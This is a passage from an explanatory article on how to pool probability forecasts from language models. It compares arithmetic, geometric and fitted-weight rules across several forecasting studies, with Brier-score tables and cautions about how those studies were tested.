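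A linear pool can also combine a forecasting system with a market price. On 1,610 prediction-market questions, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111 (lower is better). A pool with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106, better than both. On ForecastBench's market questions, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, while the pool scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone. The researchers fitted the weights for each question on the other questions, so a question's answer did not affect its own weights.

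### Pairs of weaker models

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether two weaker language models can together match a stronger one. They took ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models and formed 16 groups, some with members in common. The models in each group had all answered the same 1,000 or more questions. The strongest model in each group served as the benchmark, and every possible pair of the others made 1,121 pairs in total:

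| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs within 5% of its score or better | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Geometric pool | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Harmonic mean | 4.1% | 31.1% | 58.7% |
| Log-odds with fitted weights | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |
| Linear with fitted weights | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |

Among the rules with equal weights, the best one depends on the measure. The arithmetic mean matched the strongest model more often than the geometric pool did, but the geometric pool came within 5% of it more often. On a smaller set of 97 pairs, from groups with at least 4,000 questions in common, the arithmetic mean did better on both measures. It matched the strongest model in 12.4% of pairs, compared with 7.2% for the geometric pool, and came within 5% in 18.6%, compared with 14.4%.

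The linear rule with fitted weights looks like the clear winner, but it is not an ordinary linear pool, because its weights need not sum to 1. For each pair, Peng and colleagues chose the two non-negative weights that gave the best Brier score on half of the questions, and then tested them on the other half. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large in one group, the fitted rule was

pooled probability = 0.4535 × p₁ + 0.2284 × p₂.

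If both models give an event 0.9, this rule gives it 0.61, so it lacks the unanimity property of a true linear pool. It also treats "yes" and "no" differently. If you reverse the question, so that both models answer 0.1, the same weights give 0.07, which implies 0.93 for the original event. A rule like this helps if the models give "yes" too much probability.

The fitted log-odds rule cannot make the same correction. It multiplies log-odds by weights that are never negative, so two forecasts above 50% never produce a pooled forecast below 50%. This may explain much of the gap between 28.1% and 7.5%. If so, the gap is weak evidence of how arithmetic and geometric averaging themselves compare.

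The fitted weights support this explanation. In nine of the 16 groups, the weights of the best linear pair sum to between 0.66 and 0.80. In the other seven, they sum to between 0.99 and 1.06, close to the total of 1 in an ordinary linear pool. All five groups that Peng and colleagues single out for the largest gains are among the nine with the lower sums.

The best corrected single model matched the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, compared with 11 for the best linear pair, and it matched the best pair in only 2. Pairing therefore seems to add something that correcting a single model does not. But a pair had more chances to match by luck, since the groups contain 1,121 pairs and only 190 weaker models to correct.

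The researchers also used the test questions to identify the strongest model, which made it harder to beat, and to pick the best pair in each group, which made success more likely. Someone choosing a pair in advance should therefore expect a lower success rate than 11 in 16. The 28.1% is a better guide, because it counts every pair. Even that may be slightly too high, because the random split could put closely related questions in both halves, such as "rain in both cities" and "rain in City A but not in City B".

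Adding more models hardly helped. The best linear combination matched the strongest model in 11 groups of two, 12 groups of three, and 11 groups of four or five.

### When 50% beats every average

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* found larger differences between the simple rules, but on much worse forecasts. Fifteen language models answered questions from the Manifold prediction market without searching the web. The main test had 94 questions whose answers became known only after the models' training data ended:

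| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

The geometric pool did worse than the median. For the ten larger models alone, the arithmetic mean scored 0.312, the median 0.343 and the geometric pool 0.360.

This is weak evidence that the arithmetic mean combines information well, because the forecasts contained hardly any. In pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, the mean gave the higher probability to the one that happened only 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. When forecasts are this poor, the rule that stays closest to 50% does best, and the arithmetic mean tends to stay closer than the geometric pool.

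The neural network and the logistic regression learned how to combine the models from 160 older questions. The regression gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a higher probability from one of those nine lowers the combined forecast, which cannot happen in a linear pool. The regression did better than the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its better average score came from large gains on fewer than half of them. The neural network did better than the mean on 62, although its average score was worse than the regression's.

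A much simpler formula scored 0.243. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a probability, so that a difference of zero becomes 50%. But the result always lies between 27% and 73%, which prevents very bad scores, and many of the 94 questions were also used to find the formula. These results aren't strong evidence for learned rules, but they suggest that disagreements between models can be informative.

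Better information would have improved these forecasts far more than better pooling. On the study's original 208 questions, the mean of the models' forecasts scored 0.266. Manifold's prices in August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, scored 0.132 on the same questions. The system in *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.100 on 64 live markets with its search tool and 0.361 without it.

### Repeated runs and mixed teams

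Murphy ran one forecasting system five times on each of 400 ForecastBench questions. Averaging more runs improved the results. The geometric pool did slightly better than the arithmetic mean, but not consistently.

In this system, the geometric pool has the practical advantage of being less affected by failed runs. When a run fails, for example because a connection times out, the program enters 50%. If four runs give 0.95 and the fifth fails, the arithmetic mean falls to 0.86 and the geometric pool only to 0.91, because 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0. If the program entered 0 instead, the advantage would reverse, with an arithmetic mean of 0.76 and a geometric pool of 0.

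A further calibration step, like the one that helped so much in *AIA Forecaster*, produced no clear gain for Murphy's main model. Extremising therefore can't be assumed to help, even when the forecasters are language models and the questions come from the same benchmark.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) varied the mix of models in the pool but always combined the forecasts by arithmetic mean, keeping the result between 5% and 95%. They pooled five forecasts per question and tried all 101 ways of dividing those five among five models, with at most three from any one model. On their scale, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0 and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

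The best team on Aitchison and colleagues' 113 questions had two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The best team without Grok 4 scored about 1.7 points lower, although Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the remaining models made very similar forecasts. The researchers chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it and give no confidence intervals, so the exact figures may differ on other questions. Still, a fifth forecast plausibly helps more if it comes from a model that makes different mistakes.

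### What favours one rule over another

The results conflict less once you consider how confident the forecasts were. Suppose two forecasters give an event 0.9 and 0.6. The table shows how much each rule's expected Brier score exceeds that of a perfect forecaster, depending on how often such events really happen:

| Rule | Pooled probability | If 85% happen | If 65% happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.750 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
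| Geometric pool | 0.786 | 0.0041 | 0.0185 |
| Mean, extremised by √3 | 0.870 | 0.0004 | 0.0485 |

The forecasts in *AIA Forecaster* were too cautious, like those in the 85% column, so extremising helped. The forecasts in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* were far too confident, like those in the 65% column, so the arithmetic mean beat the geometric pool, and forecasting 50% every time beat both. Jose and colleagues' results on trimming also differed between growth and inflation because one set of forecasts was too cautious and the other too confident.

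You need past results to tell which situation you are in, preferably from the same forecasters on similar questions. Without past results, the arithmetic mean is the safer choice. It did almost as well as the best plain average in *AIA Forecaster*, and it loses less than the alternatives when the forecasters are overconfident.

Small differences between rules also require careful testing. When Murphy compared 12 versions of his system, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores and differences between versions for less than 3%. Two pooling rules tested on different questions can therefore get very different scores even when neither is better. Testing both on the same questions removes most of this problem.

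### Yes-or-no questions have no unlisted outcomes

All the tests on language models described here use yes-or-no questions. A forecaster who gives "yes" 0.7 has also given "no" 0.3, so no outcome is ever missing. These tests therefore cannot show whether zero filling works better than using a floor, averaging over listers or asking again. Murphy leaves questions with more than two outcomes to future work.

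A missing forecast is a different problem from a forecast that leaves out an outcome. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, 4 of the 1,410 requests for a forecast on the 94 questions produced no usable number. The simple averages skipped them and the learned rules filled in the model's average answer on the older questions, so neither counted a missing forecast as 0.

The tests also avoid most of the problems that zeros cause. Murphy's system submits only probabilities between 2% and 98%, and the superforecasters' zeros were replaced with 0.001. Peng and colleagues say that, under all their rules, they set the pool to 0 if one forecast is 0 and none is 1. Taken literally, this lets one forecaster veto an outcome even under the arithmetic mean.

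A near-tie on yes-or-no questions therefore gives little reason to expect one on open lists. In the council election with a 20% chance for Davis, the linear pool's average Brier score was 0.057 better than the geometric pool's, entirely because forecasters left names off their lists. The plain averages in *AIA Forecaster* differ by at most 0.0008 on the same scale. The election is invented, so the size of its gap is not evidence about real forecasts.

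In a direct test, forecasters would write their lists independently. The organiser would save the lists, ask each forecaster about the names that only others had listed, and score every way of filling in the missing probabilities once the winner is known. FutureSim already has a suitable kind of question. The follow-up answers would also show how often a missing name meant "no chance" and how often the forecaster had not thought of it.
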